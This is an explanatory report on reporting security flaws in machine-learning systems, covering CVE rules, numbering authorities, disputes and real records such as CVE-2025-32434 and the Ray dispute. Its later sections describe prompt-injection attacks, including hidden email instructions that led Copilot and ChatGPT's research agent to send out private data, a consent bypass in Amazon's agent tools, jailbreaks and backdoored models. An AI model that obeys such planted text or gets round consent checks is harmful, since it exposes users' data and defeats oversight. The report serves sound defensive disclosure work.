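# Reporting security incidents in machine-learning systems: CVE records, public disclosure, impact analysis and lessons learned

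## What can go wrong in a machine-learning system, and what counts as an incident

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes largely from patterns learned from data, and only partly from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include spam filters, image classifiers, credit-scoring models and chatbots. Like all software, these systems have security flaws, and there are established ways to report them. Researchers tell suppliers what they have found, suppliers publish warnings and fixes, public catalogues list individual vulnerabilities by number, and organisations that have been attacked report the damage to customers, regulators or the public. Nearly all of these practices come from ordinary software security, and how well they suit machine learning depends on which part of the system went wrong.

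### The parts that attackers can reach

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a machine-learning system into its data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deploying the model, and the wider software around it. It also separates the training stage, when an algorithm fits the model to examples, from the deployment stage, when the model processes new inputs. Attackers can interfere at both stages.

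Developers of large models take much of their training data from the public internet, where strangers can publish material. Data poisoning means inserting or altering training examples so that the finished model fails in general or only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first cases to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. An attacker may need to poison very little of the data, and in conference slides Vassilev put the share as low as about 0.001%.

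Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights who knows the model's architecture can run it. Model theft means copying a model without its owner's consent, either by breaking into the system that stores the weights or by sending the running model many queries and reconstructing it from the answers. The second method is called model extraction.

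Developers save weights in model files, which other people download and open with a loading library. Some file formats also store instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and an unsafe loader executes them. Loading a file in a way that can run code hidden in it is called unsafe deserialization, and it makes opening a stranger's model equivalent to running their program. The libraries also have ordinary bugs. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite CVE-2023-25661, a vulnerability related to the machine-learning library TensorFlow, as a conventional software fault that could affect the models that depend on it.

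The server receives queries, passes them to the model and returns the answers. An intruder can attack it like any other network service, through a weak password or a missing access check. But every legitimate user can also probe the model through the server, and several kinds of attack need only that access. One is evasion, which means altering an input at the time of use so that the model misjudges it, often with changes a person would hardly notice. In the best-known cases, vision systems mistook altered stop signs for speed-limit signs.

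The application sits on top of the server. If it is built around a language model, an orchestration library typically connects the model to documents, databases, the web and other programs. When the model can also act, for instance by browsing or running commands, people call the result an agent. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the language model treats as instructions. For example, a web page might contain an instruction for an agent to forward its user's mail. The damage depends mostly on what the application lets the model do, so Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under breaches of availability, integrity and privacy.

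Some of these attacks exploit flaws in code, and others exploit what the model has learned. The NIST taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to traditional cybersecurity. A programmer can repair an unsafe loader and publish a new version, after which everyone knows which versions are bad. Evasion has no comparable repair. The widely used learning algorithms lack the security proofs that cryptographers have for some of their algorithms, and Vassilev and colleagues describe most defences as empirical, adopted because they seem to work. Bieringer and colleagues add that such attacks are generally independent of the model, so an evasion technique may work on any model that accepts inputs. This makes it hard to say whose product has the fault, and people still dispute which flaws of this sort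 should get a public identifier at all.

### How a weakness becomes an incident

The vocabulary comes from a few institutions. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program is a voluntary international effort to identify and catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. It authorises CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which include software suppliers, open-source foundations, researchers and bug-bounty firms, to assign identifiers (CVE IDs) and publish the corresponding records. According to the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, the non-profit MITRE administers the program and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity scores and product data to CVE records. The CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has helped finders and suppliers handle vulnerability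 reports since 1988.

These bodies define their terms differently. One of the definitions of "vulnerability" in NIST's own glossary begins "a bug, flaw, weakness, or exposure", which groups together most of the terms that a careful report has to distinguish. An invented case makes the differences easier to see.

Suppose volunteers maintain Larder, a small open-source library that loads saved models. Unsafe deserialization is a weakness, which means a general type of defect rather than a specific flaw in a library like Larder. MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, part of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogue of such types, defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could, in some circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities.

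Suppose that Larder 2.1 runs whatever code it finds in a model file, by default and without warning. This is a vulnerability, which the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access information, integrity means that the system and its data remain accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised people can use the system when they need it. (Papers on machine-learning attacks often say "privacy" where other security writing says "confidentiality".) The definition also includes conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. An NVD page quotes a narrower wording, which places the weakness in "computational logic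 (e.g., code)". Both wordings cover the fault in Larder, but the narrower one may not cover a fault in a model's weights.

Two organisations run Larder 2.1. A medical laboratory downloads models from a public website, while a bank loads only files that its own staff have made. The product is equally vulnerable in both places, but the exposure differs. Bieringer and colleagues, following an international standard, define exposure as the possibility that a particular attack will exploit a vulnerability. That possibility is real for the laboratory but slight for the bank. The CERT/CC similarly distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance, meaning one particular installation, because an installation may lack the configuration that an attack needs. Other organisations use "exposure" more loosely. MITRE uses "information exposure" for data reaching someone without authorisation,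 and the security company HackerOne explains the word in the CVE Program's name as a flaw that gives an intruder indirect access to a system.

An attack is the realisation of a specific threat. Suppose somebody uploads a model file containing hidden code to the public website, and a technician at the laboratory loads it. The file is an exploit, because it is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. It is also malware, because an adversary uses it to compromise a system. A researcher's harmless demonstration file would be an exploit but not malware. The hidden code sends the password of the patient database to the attacker, so the laboratory now has a security incident, which is an event that actually or potentially compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. This is an incident whether or not the attacker then used the password to read patient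 records, which the laboratory may or may not be able to determine from its log files.

If a virus scanner at the laboratory had stopped the file, the CERT/CC would still call this an incident, because its definition covers attempted violations of a security policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposed reporting system for AI flaws, defines an incident as a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, so a blocked file would probably not count. Two organisations that use different definitions can therefore correctly report very different totals for the same year.

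A serious incident can occur without a vulnerability. For example, an intruder may log in with a stolen password and copy a laboratory's model weights while all the software involved works as designed. A vulnerability may also never lead to an incident, because a researcher may find it and the maintainers may fix it before anyone else notices.

"AI incident" is a broader term than "security incident". Bieringer and colleagues use "AI security incident" only for events caused by attacks, and note that the broader class centres on harm and may not involve an attacker. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian because of its own error, that is an AI incident but not an AI security incident.

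"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms. It covers any condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an AI system's security, safety or other policy, with or without malicious intent, and whether or not harm has occurred. Longpre and colleagues chose it so that people can report a problem without first deciding whether it is a vulnerability, a hazard (the safety engineer's word for conditions that may lead to an incident) or an incident. The fault in Larder is a flaw, and so is a chatbot's tendency to give dangerous instructions when a user phrases the request as fiction, although a CNA might well decline to call the latter a vulnerability.

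### Two documents that readers confuse

A vulnerability record describes what could happen to any user of a product, while an incident report describes what happened to particular victims. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates sources that describe potential weaknesses from sources that document real events, the people affected and the consequences. For the Larder case, the record and the report would look roughly like this.

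| | Vulnerability record | Incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Larder, the product | The break-in at the laboratory |
| Usual author | A CNA, often the supplier | The victim, its investigators or an outside compiler |
| Contents | Versions up to 2.1 affected, 2.2 repaired; unsafe deserialization; links to an advisory | When the technician loaded the file, what the attacker took, whose data were at risk |
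| Use to a reader | Find and repair one's own copies | Judge whether one's data were involved; avoid the same chain of events |

Under the CVE rules, a record must identify at least one product that is affected or whose status is still unknown, and give the type or cause of the vulnerability, preferably in CWE terms. Neither requirement covers who was harmed. The core fields of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI-related harms, include the organisation that deployed the system and the parties it harmed or nearly harmed.

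A CVE ID identifies a vulnerability and is not evidence that anyone has broken into a system. Incidents can happen without one, as when a thief uses a stolen password, so the lack of a CVE ID is not evidence of safety. CVE records and incident reports also do not match one to one. One vulnerability in a popular loader may lead to dozens of incidents at unrelated organisations, and a single incident may involve several vulnerabilities in different products.

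### From discovery to lessons

Suppose a researcher finds the fault in Larder before any attacker does. Her discovery helps nobody else until she reports it. The CERT/CC treats reports as the input to coordinated disclosure, the practice of first telling those who can fix a vulnerability and then publishing at an agreed time. She sends her report to the maintainers or, if they do not answer, to a coordinator. The maintainers try to reproduce the fault and work out which versions have it. If they confirm it, a CNA assigns a CVE ID. The maintainers write a fix, warn other suppliers whose products contain Larder, and publish an advisory, which tells users what is affected and what to do. Disclosure is rarely a single event, since the maintainers, the other suppliers and the public may each learn of the fault at a different time.

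Users do most of the remaining work. They search their machines for Larder 2.1, use severity scores to help decide how urgent the problem is, and install the new version. This removes the vulnerable copies one by one. The CERT/CC calls it vulnerability management and distinguishes it from disclosure, which repairs the product.

The laboratory, by contrast, starts with the intrusion. Its staff notice an odd login to the patient database, shut the intruder out and trace the attack back to the model file. If nobody has yet reported the fault in Larder, their investigation uncovers it, and they become finders with their own report to send. Meanwhile, they have to establish which records the attacker could have read and which the attacker did read, and check whether the law requires them to notify a regulator or the patients.

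Many cases never get this far. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers who look for AI flaws did not know of the existing channels for reporting them. Operators can also fix a faulty cloud service or misconfigured website in place, and the CERT/CC observes that they often do so without public disclosure. Companies offer many machine-learning models only as hosted services, so a serious flaw can appear and be fixed without any public record.

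If the laboratory publishes a post-incident report, it should explain what happened and why, what the event affected and what the laboratory will change. Others can learn from the report only if it is specific. For example, if the laboratory writes that its loader ran code from downloaded files by default, and that staff have now switched this off, other laboratories will know which setting to check. They could not learn this from a general statement that the laboratory has strengthened its security.

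## How a vulnerability gets a CVE ID and a published record

The CVE Program leaves the work of examining vulnerabilities and assigning CVE IDs to its CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). There are nearly 500 of them, according to *All American CVE Rejects*, an article by the security company runZero on disputed and withdrawn records. All CNAs are bound by the same operational rules, and version 4.2.0 of these took effect on 25 August 2026. In the rules, "must" marks an obligation, "should" a recommendation and "may" a free choice. The central rule on when to assign an ID uses "should", so even that rule is only a recommendation.

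### Finding the right CNA

Every CNA publishes a scope definition that sets out which vulnerabilities it handles. A supplier usually lists its own products. Research firms and coordinators cover vulnerabilities they find or handle, unless another CNA has a more specific scope that covers them. Each CNA reports to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. Roots report to top-level Roots, which include MITRE and CISA. MITRE also runs the program's secretariat and acts as a CNA of last resort, which assigns IDs when no other CNA is suitable or when the suitable one refuses.

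Suppose a software foundation maintains Larder, the invented library whose version 2.1 runs code hidden in model files, and is the CNA for all its projects. The researcher who found the fault looks up the foundation in the CVE program's public list and asks it for an ID. If she writes to the wrong CNA, that CNA should refer her to the foundation or forward her report itself.

If Larder had no such foundation, the request would go to the CNA of last resort. MITRE prefers requests from the supplier, but it accepts one from the finder if the supplier is unwilling or does not answer. The finder has to identify what is affected, categorise the vulnerability and declare in good faith that it is valid and has no ID yet. MITRE does not take over coordination, so the finder still has to contact the maintainers. The rules also let a CNA of last resort save effort by not notifying suppliers that are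 not CNAs. The volunteers who maintain a small machine-learning library may therefore learn of a CVE record about their own software only after it is published.

Sometimes more than one CNA can assign the ID. If the researcher's employer is also a CNA, both it and the foundation could do so, and one vulnerability could end up with two IDs. Under the rules, the CNAs are to work it out together and, if they cannot, take the matter to the lowest body in the hierarchy that oversees both. CNAs should also ask requesters whether they have already approached another CNA. CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a trial of a "claiming dibs" protocol, in which a CNA signals to the others that it intends to assign an ID.

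### First refusal and the 72-hour limits

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, here the foundation, has the right of first refusal. If it refuses, the next step depends on whether the vulnerability is already public.

If it is public, the foundation has 72 hours. If the foundation declines, does not respond or has announced in advance that it will not assign an ID, the Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must direct a CNA of last resort or another suitable CNA to assign an ID as quickly as possible, and at most 72 hours after the Root learned of the refusal.

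It is less clear when the first 72 hours begin. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe a case from around the turn of the year in which a supplier's CNA did not consider a reported issue a vulnerability. A second CNA took up the dispute for the researcher and eventually published the record. During the discussion, someone clarified that the 72 hours should run only from the determination that a vulnerability exists, not from the first report. That reading sets no deadline for the determination itself. It also fits poorly with the text of the rule, under which 72 hours without a response is one of the triggers for sending the determination to the Root. The revision log for version 4.2.0 lists no change on this point.

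Under the rules, the 72-hour limit does not apply to a vulnerability that is still secret, and the response need only be "timely". If the foundation concludes that there is no vulnerability, the researcher has to open a dispute. If it agrees that there is one but chooses not to assign an ID, she can go straight to a CNA of last resort. Some CNAs have a policy, which MITRE calls a "bug bar", of not assigning IDs to vulnerabilities below a certain level of risk. If a researcher goes to MITRE after such a refusal, her request goes into the same queue as all the others.

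A CNA can also lose its right of first refusal. A rule added in version 4.2.0 requires it to offer a way to request an ID without accepting terms that restrict assigning IDs or publishing records. If a supplier accepts reports only through a bug bounty program that requires participants to keep silent, it has effectively waived this right, and the finder may ask another CNA.

### The conditions for assignment

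Rule 4.2.2.1 sets three conditions. A CNA should assign an ID if

1. it has reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists,
2. somebody has publicly disclosed the vulnerability or is expected to, and
3. the vulnerability falls within the CNA's scope.

Most of the difficulty with machine learning lies in the first condition, because the rules leave much of the decision about what counts as a vulnerability to the CNA's judgement. "Reasonable evidence" is also a modest standard. MITRE, for instance, checks for it "to the extent practical", so an ID does not prove that anyone besides the finder has reproduced the fault.

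Under Rule 4.2.7, CNAs are to assign IDs to vulnerabilities whether or not a fix is available. The foundation could therefore publish a record for Larder while its users have no fix to install and can only stop opening strangers' files. A flaw in a model that nobody knows how to repair could also get an ID, provided that it counts as a vulnerability.

### One ID or several

The CNA then has to decide how many vulnerabilities there are. Faults in a single product count separately if they are independently fixable, meaning that a programmer could repair one and leave the other. If Larder 2.1 runs hidden code and also crashes on oversized files, and each problem needs its own repair, the foundation should assign two IDs. If one fault arises only because of the other, they count as a single vulnerability. When the CNA cannot tell, it should assign a single ID.

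Rule 4.2.13 allows only one ID when several products share the same vulnerable code. If a model server, a data-labelling tool and a photo app all include Larder's loading code, all three suppliers cite the same ID in their advisories. Updating the photo app to the repaired version of Larder does not count as a new vulnerability. If the app's supplier is a CNA and finds the fault while testing its own app, it must notify the foundation and give the foundation the first chance to assign an ID.

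Suppose a file format for models, called Crate, can hold both weights and program code. Its specification describes a safe mode in which the reading program ignores the code. Three companies write their own Crate readers from scratch, and none of them uses the safe mode. Under rule 4.2.14, each reader gets its own ID because Crate can be used safely and each company failed to do so. If Crate had no safe mode, every reader that followed the specification would be vulnerable, and all of them would share one ID under the same rule.

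A CNA that is unsure whether several products share code, or whether the format can be used safely, should assign separate IDs. Uncertainty therefore leads to fewer IDs within one product but more across several. These counting rules affect comparisons of machine-learning libraries based on CVE totals. A flaw in one popular loader may expose hundreds of products to attack but add only one CVE ID, while a format that many programmers misunderstand adds one for each product that uses it incorrectly.

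### From reservation to publication

A CVE ID starts out as reserved, meaning a CNA has set the number aside but published nothing under it. The CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags* lists two other states, published and rejected. The foundation must tell the researcher the number, and she, the maintainers and other suppliers can then use it in their private correspondence and draft advisories. The year in an ID may be the year the ID was reserved, the vulnerability was first publicly disclosed or the record was published, so it is a poor guide to when a fault became known.

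After reserving an ID for Larder, the foundation must reject it if nobody discloses the vulnerability. The CVE record must not be the first and only disclosure, so an advisory or another public page about the vulnerability has to be online before the record is published or at the same time.

Once the foundation has made the ID public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. If the researcher mentions the ID on her blog first, the foundation should publish within 72 hours of finding out. When a CNA misses its own 72-hour limit, the Root may direct a CNA of last resort to publish instead.

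All these time limits start at disclosure. None of them restricts how long the maintainers may keep the vulnerability secret while they fix it, because the CVE Program has no disclosure policy of its own and leaves disclosure decisions to the CNAs and everyone else involved.

### Reading a record: CVE-2025-32434

A record must name a product and a type of weakness, and include a description in English and at least one link to a public page about the vulnerability. It should also identify the fixed versions, but this is not required. Since version 4.2.0 of the rules, a CNA that does not yet know the type of weakness may publish the record without it and add it later. Some records also need a tag, such as "exclusively-hosted-service", which marks vulnerabilities in products that exist only as services on a supplier's own machines, as many commercial models do.

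CVE-2025-32434, published in April 2025, describes a flaw in PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running neural networks. PyTorch's `torch.load` function opens saved models, and its `weights_only=True` option is meant to load only the numbers and block anything that could run as code. The flaw allowed a malicious file to run commands even with this option on.

Several databases republish the record, including GCVE (2025), the Luxembourg incident-response centre CIRCL (2025) and the open-source vulnerability database OSV (*CVE-2025-32434*, 2025).

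| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assigner | GitHub_M |
| Affected versions | 2.5.1 and earlier |
| Fixed version | 2.6.0 |
| Type of weakness | CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data |
| Published | 18 April 2025, 15:48 UTC |
| Reference at publication | PyTorch's advisory, GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6 |
| Source of discovery | "UNKNOWN" |

"GitHub_M" stands for GitHub, which hosts PyTorch's code, so the host rather than the supplier acted as CNA. The version numbers come from the prose description. Apart from explaining what PyTorch is, the description has two sentences, which name the function and the option and give the last vulnerable version and the first fixed one.

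The dates fit the rules. According to GCVE's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), the advisory appeared in GitHub's database at 15:19 UTC on the same day, 29 minutes before the record. The entry, which GitHub last modified on 29 August 2025, also links to the PyTorch code change that fixed the fault.

In the advisory, as reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, the finder points out that PyTorch's own documentation treated `weights_only=True` as safe, and that people turned the option on because they knew loading without it was dangerous. Even the most careful users were therefore exposed. The record omits this, so someone who read only the record would learn which version to install, but might not realise that a recommended precaution had failed and that model files they had already opened with it should be checked again.

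The description also omits the finder's name. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a security company's copy of the advisory, credits Ji'an Zhou. The rules forbid credits in a record's description, but a CNA may put them in a separate field.

The entries above do not record when Zhou reported the fault, how long PyTorch took to repair it, or whether anyone used it in an attack and, if so, who the victims were and which model files were malicious. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a page on a tracking site, notes that the vulnerability is not in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, CISA's separate list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. This does not rule out an attack, because one made through a model file at a single company could easily go unnoticed or unreported.

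Many people get PyTorch through another supplier, so the fixed version listed in the record is only part of the information they need. The Debian Linux distribution, for example, updated its own PyTorch package more than seven months after the record was published. OSV's copy of the record now also links to Debian's announcement, dated December 2025.

### Corrections, rejections and disputes

CNAs can change a record after publication. They should correct material errors and add important information, such as the release of a fix, though they may weigh the effort of an update against the age of the record. They can also merge two IDs that describe the same vulnerability, or split an ID that covers several.

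A CNA withdraws an ID by rejecting it, and must explain why. It must reject IDs that it reserved but never used, and it may reject a published record, for example because the vulnerability does not exist or already has another ID. A record tagged "disputed" stays published, with a note on what the parties disagree about. The tag may be temporary or stay indefinitely.

Suppose Larder's maintainers object to their record because the manual has always warned that model files can run code. The dispute policy of the CVE Program (2022) describes a similar case, in which a researcher claims a vulnerability, the developer answers that the software behaves as intended, and nobody has enough information to prove either side right. The maintainers would send their reasons in writing, ideally with evidence, to the CNA responsible for the record. The CNA has three business days to acknowledge the dispute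 and five more to decide. If it wants an extension of more than 15 business days, the maintainers may take the dispute to the Root.

If the CNA accepts the objection, it changes the record. If it does not, the maintainers can repeat the procedure with the Root and then with the top-level Root. The final appeal is to the Council of Roots, which may take up the case or let the previous decision stand. If the objection succeeds but the CNA still refuses to edit the record, a CNA of last resort adds the "disputed" tag and the reasons.

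These time limits may have changed. According to CVE Program minutes (2025), a working group had nearly finished drafting a dispute procedure in January 2025, and the 2026 rules refer to the policy without repeating its deadlines. In practice, the process is less orderly than the policy suggests. Participants at the January 2026 meeting agreed that the program coordinates its cases largely through email threads between organisations, which slows disputes and makes a case's history hard to trace. MITRE reports that disputes arise more often after publication than before, typically because the supplier had no process for handling security reports or communication had broken down.

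### Who pays for the program and who controls it

In April 2025 the program nearly lost its funding. CISA extended MITRE's contract with the US government only the night before it was due to expire. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* put the contract at $57.8 million and the extension at 11 months, to 16 March 2026. CISA and MITRE renegotiated before that date. According to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), the CVE Board learned in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", and unnamed sources said that the program now appeared to have a protected line in CISA's budget. The terms remain secret, and MITRE has refused a Board member's repeated requests to see the contract. Under the operational rules, the Board approves rule changes and can strip a CNA of its status, but CSO Online describes the Board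 as largely advisory, with MITRE making the final decisions on operations. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported in June on a plan to write CISA's role into law through the 2027 defence bill, which could give that role a firmer legal basis.

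## Which machine-learning flaws qualify for a CVE ID

The CVE Program has no separate test for machine learning. Under rule 4.2.3, a CNA must not decide whether to assign an ID based solely on the type of technology, and the rule's examples include cloud services, artificial intelligence and machine learning. A CNA that rejects a report about a chatbot therefore needs a reason that could also apply to other software, such as a web server. The rules offer several such reasons, and whether they apply depends mostly on what the attacker gains and which part of the system is at fault.

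### The rules a CNA applies

Seven of the CVE Program rules decide most machine-learning cases.

| Rule | Instruction to the CNA | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.2 | Do not count behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability | should not |
| 4.1.3 | Count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities | should |
| 4.1.6 | Do not count a way around an inherently imperfect detection or protection technique | should not |
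| 4.1.7 | Do not count general-purpose code that somebody wrote to be malicious | must not |
| 4.1.8 | Decide freely whether to count a product that somebody has modified to make it malicious | may |
| 4.2.10 | Do not assign IDs for products that were never publicly available | should not |
| 4.4.3 | Assign an ID if an honest effort leaves the matter unclear | should |

Security impacts include an attacker gaining access, a target becoming less available, and any other violation of a security policy. This last category is broad because a policy can be unwritten.

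Under the rules, if a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. No such rule applies when a supplier decides that its product has no vulnerability, so a supplier's denial carries less weight than its admission.

Rule 4.4.3 favours the finder in doubtful cases. The program reasons that an ID lets people identify and discuss a "vulnerability-like" issue even if they disagree about what to call it. If a consensus on such issues develops later, the program must consider changing its rules. A new kind of machine-learning flaw could therefore receive IDs before people agree on whether it belongs in the catalogue.

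### Unsafe loading and insecure defaults

By default, the invented library Larder 2.1 runs code hidden in model files. CNAs should count a default setting as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation or if its effect on security would surprise users, and Larder's default probably meets both conditions.

The maintainers' best defence is that their manual has always warned about this. A CNA may accept that defence when a default is consistently well documented and widely known. A single sentence in a manual would hardly be enough if most people who download models have never heard of the danger. CNAs do not have to make this exception, so two of them could reach different decisions on the same facts. If the maintainers then make safe loading the default, they weaken their case, because other CNAs should treat the change as an admission.

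The answer changes if Larder blocks code by default and a technician turns that protection off to open a stranger's file, because CNAs should not count a well-documented change by an authorised user as a vulnerability. PyTorch's CVE-2025-32434 was simpler than either version of Larder because an option that was supposed to block code failed to do so. In all these cases, any ID belongs to the loading library. The stranger's malicious file does not get one, for the same reason that a computer virus doesn't.

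The CVE Program has been slow to decide how to treat insecure defaults. Its *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for December list a vote on allowing IDs for them as a topic for future meetings, and it was still listed in late January 2025. Version 4.2.0 of the rules, from August 2026, added more guidance on how to judge insecure defaults.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Ray, an open-source framework from the company Anyscale for spreading machine-learning work over many computers. Anyone who could reach Ray's job-submission interface could run code on those computers without logging in. CVE-2023-48022 describes this as a vulnerability. Anyscale replied that the behaviour was intended and that its documentation told users to run Ray only inside a strictly controlled network. The CVE record is tagged "disputed".

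In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using exposed Ray servers since September 2023 to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency, among other things. Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay. In November 2025 it described a second campaign, in which attackers turned exposed Ray clusters into a botnet that spread by itself.

The current rules offer some support to both sides of the dispute. An interface that runs commands without a login allows direct exploitation, but Anyscale had documented the limits of safe use, and an administrator who opened Ray to the internet had ignored them. Newer CVE Program guidance on using AI tools to assess vulnerabilities would favour Anyscale. It advises against assigning an ID when the only installations that expose a flaw are unsupported or have no meaningful security relevance in practice. Read literally, the condition about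 unsupported installations could have denied an ID to a flaw that attackers went on using for two years. Users often run software in ways that its supplier does not support, and attackers look for those installations.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection that leaks private data harms confidentiality, so it has a security impact. The CWE catalogue also lists prompt injection as CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". CIRCL's copy of the entry describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that the language model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's instructions. According to its history, Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024 for version 4.16 of the catalogue. The entry includes parts of two proposals from 2023, and MITRE was still revising it in April 2026.

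The definition places the fault in how a product constructs its prompts, so this kind of flaw can have a normal CVE record with a named product and version numbers. CIRCL lists one from February 2025, CVE-2024-3303, for the enterprise edition of GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track tasks. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, which is an entry in a project's task list. The record covers versions from 16.0 onwards and identifies 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 as the first safe releases in their series, so an administrator can tell whether to upgrade without knowing anything about language models.

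A more recent record, CVE-2026-78379, appeared on 25 August 2026 and concerns Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, which include a tool that runs Python code, normally after a person has consented. GCVE reports that a crafted prompt could pass a setting through a second tool to bypass the consent request, which might let a remote attacker run code on the agent's host machine. Amazon fixed the bypass in version 0.8.5, but the fix probably does not make the underlying language model any better at recognising hostile prompts. An ID for prompt injection therefore usually marks one route to harm that the supplier has closed, and other routes may remain.

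Many suppliers also screen incoming text for hostile instructions. These filters are inherently imperfect, and under rule 4.1.6 a new wording that gets past one is not a vulnerability by itself. If the hostile text then causes the application to send out private files, the leak may still qualify. A finder who wants an ID should therefore report what the application disclosed or did, and mention the filter bypass only as a step in the attack.

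A CVE ID is harder to justify for a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text. The user gets a chatbot to write instructions that its supplier has banned, but does not read anyone's data or disrupt the service for others. The only remaining argument is that the user has violated a security policy, and it is unclear under the rules whether a ban on certain topics counts as one. A supplier might call it a safety or content policy, but a finder might reply that a ban on writing malware is meant to protect security.

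Even if the finder wins that argument, rule 4.1.6 is still an obstacle, because a model's learned refusals are imperfect too. The rule allows exceptions for a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and for a specific vulnerability in its implementation. For example, if a chatbot's filter ignored every message over 10,000 characters, the supplier would need to fix a programming error, and a CNA could reasonably assign an ID. A CNA would probably not assign one for a cleverly worded request that produced the same forbidden text.

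But if a chatbot can take actions, a jailbreak might make it run a command that its user has no right to run. The user has then gained access, and the case looks much like the one at Amazon.

### Adversarial images and poisoned models

Adversarial images are a form of evasion, which the CWE catalogue covers as CWE-1039. According to the AI security company Robust Intelligence (2024), the July 2024 edition updated this entry as an AI-related weakness, and a CWE working group discusses which community submissions fall within the catalogue's scope. For a CVE ID, the finder also needs an affected product and a security impact, and the same attack can have very different effects in different products.

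A photo album that files an altered picture of a cat under "dogs" does not compromise anyone's security. But if a door lock with face recognition opens for a stranger in specially printed glasses, the stranger has gained access, and a CNA has good grounds to assign an ID. A malware scanner that uses a learned classifier is a harder case. An attacker who alters a malicious file until the scanner passes it has clearly defeated a security product, but malware detection is the standard example of an inherently imperfect technique, so the CNA should refuse to assign an ID. Bieringer and colleagues list bypassed malware detectors among the attacks on AI that people have carried out in practice, but a reader who searched only CVE records could easily miss them.

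Whether a poisoned public model qualifies for a CVE ID depends on how the attacker published it. Training a model with a hidden trigger and uploading it under an invented name resembles writing malware. CNAs must not assign IDs to general-purpose malicious code, although it is debatable whether a file of weights counts as code. If the attacker instead breaks into a well-known developer's account and replaces a popular model with a tampered copy, a CNA may assign an ID, because the CVE program lists trojan horses, backdoors and similar supply-chain compromises as possible vulnerabilities. In that case, an ID would help people identify which copy to delete.

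The rules fit less well when the training data was poisoned before the model's release. A developer might train a model on text from the public web, including some that an attacker planted, and release it with a backdoor already inside. Nobody has modified the product since its release. A CNA could still rely on the general definition of a vulnerability, but it would have to use its own judgement. It should refuse to assign an ID if the developer never made the model publicly available, and it must refuse if a researcher built the backdoor for teaching or research.

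### Flaws in hosted services

A flaw in a model can qualify even if the supplier runs the model only on its own machines. Unlike a bank's internal fraud detector, a chatbot that anyone can subscribe to is publicly available in the ordinary sense, even though nobody can download it. The CNA must add the "exclusively-hosted-service" tag to the record for a flaw in such a chatbot, unless the flaw also affects a version that customers install themselves.

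A flaw in a hosted service can still warrant a CVE ID after the supplier has repaired it. The CVE rules give two reasons for publishing a vulnerability and assigning an ID: it could cause significant harm, or somebody other than the supplier needs to act or assess the risk. Both reasons still partly apply after a repair, although the usual objection is that customers have nothing to do because everyone is using the new version within hours. For example, a company whose employees used a leaking assistant for six months may need to find out what it could have leaked.

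Some large suppliers already issue "no action" CVEs, which the Board's notes from December 2024 describe as records of cloud vulnerabilities that may pose a risk but require nothing from users. Microsoft introduced them in June 2024, and Google followed with a similar scheme. Board members worried that other CNAs might misunderstand what the new practice required of them. In September 2025, members still described vulnerabilities in cloud and AI services as a topic the program might need to consider in the future.

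Whether a flaw receives a CVE ID can depend on the supplier. In June 2025, the research group Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that can search a company's mail and documents. An attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft repaired the service itself and published CVE-2025-32711, even though customers had nothing to install.

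In September, the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, a flaw in the Deep Research agent of OpenAI's ChatGPT. The attack also began with an email containing hidden instructions. If a user had connected the agent to a Gmail account and asked it to look through the mail, the agent could send private information to the attacker directly from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Radware's disclosure did not include a CVE ID.

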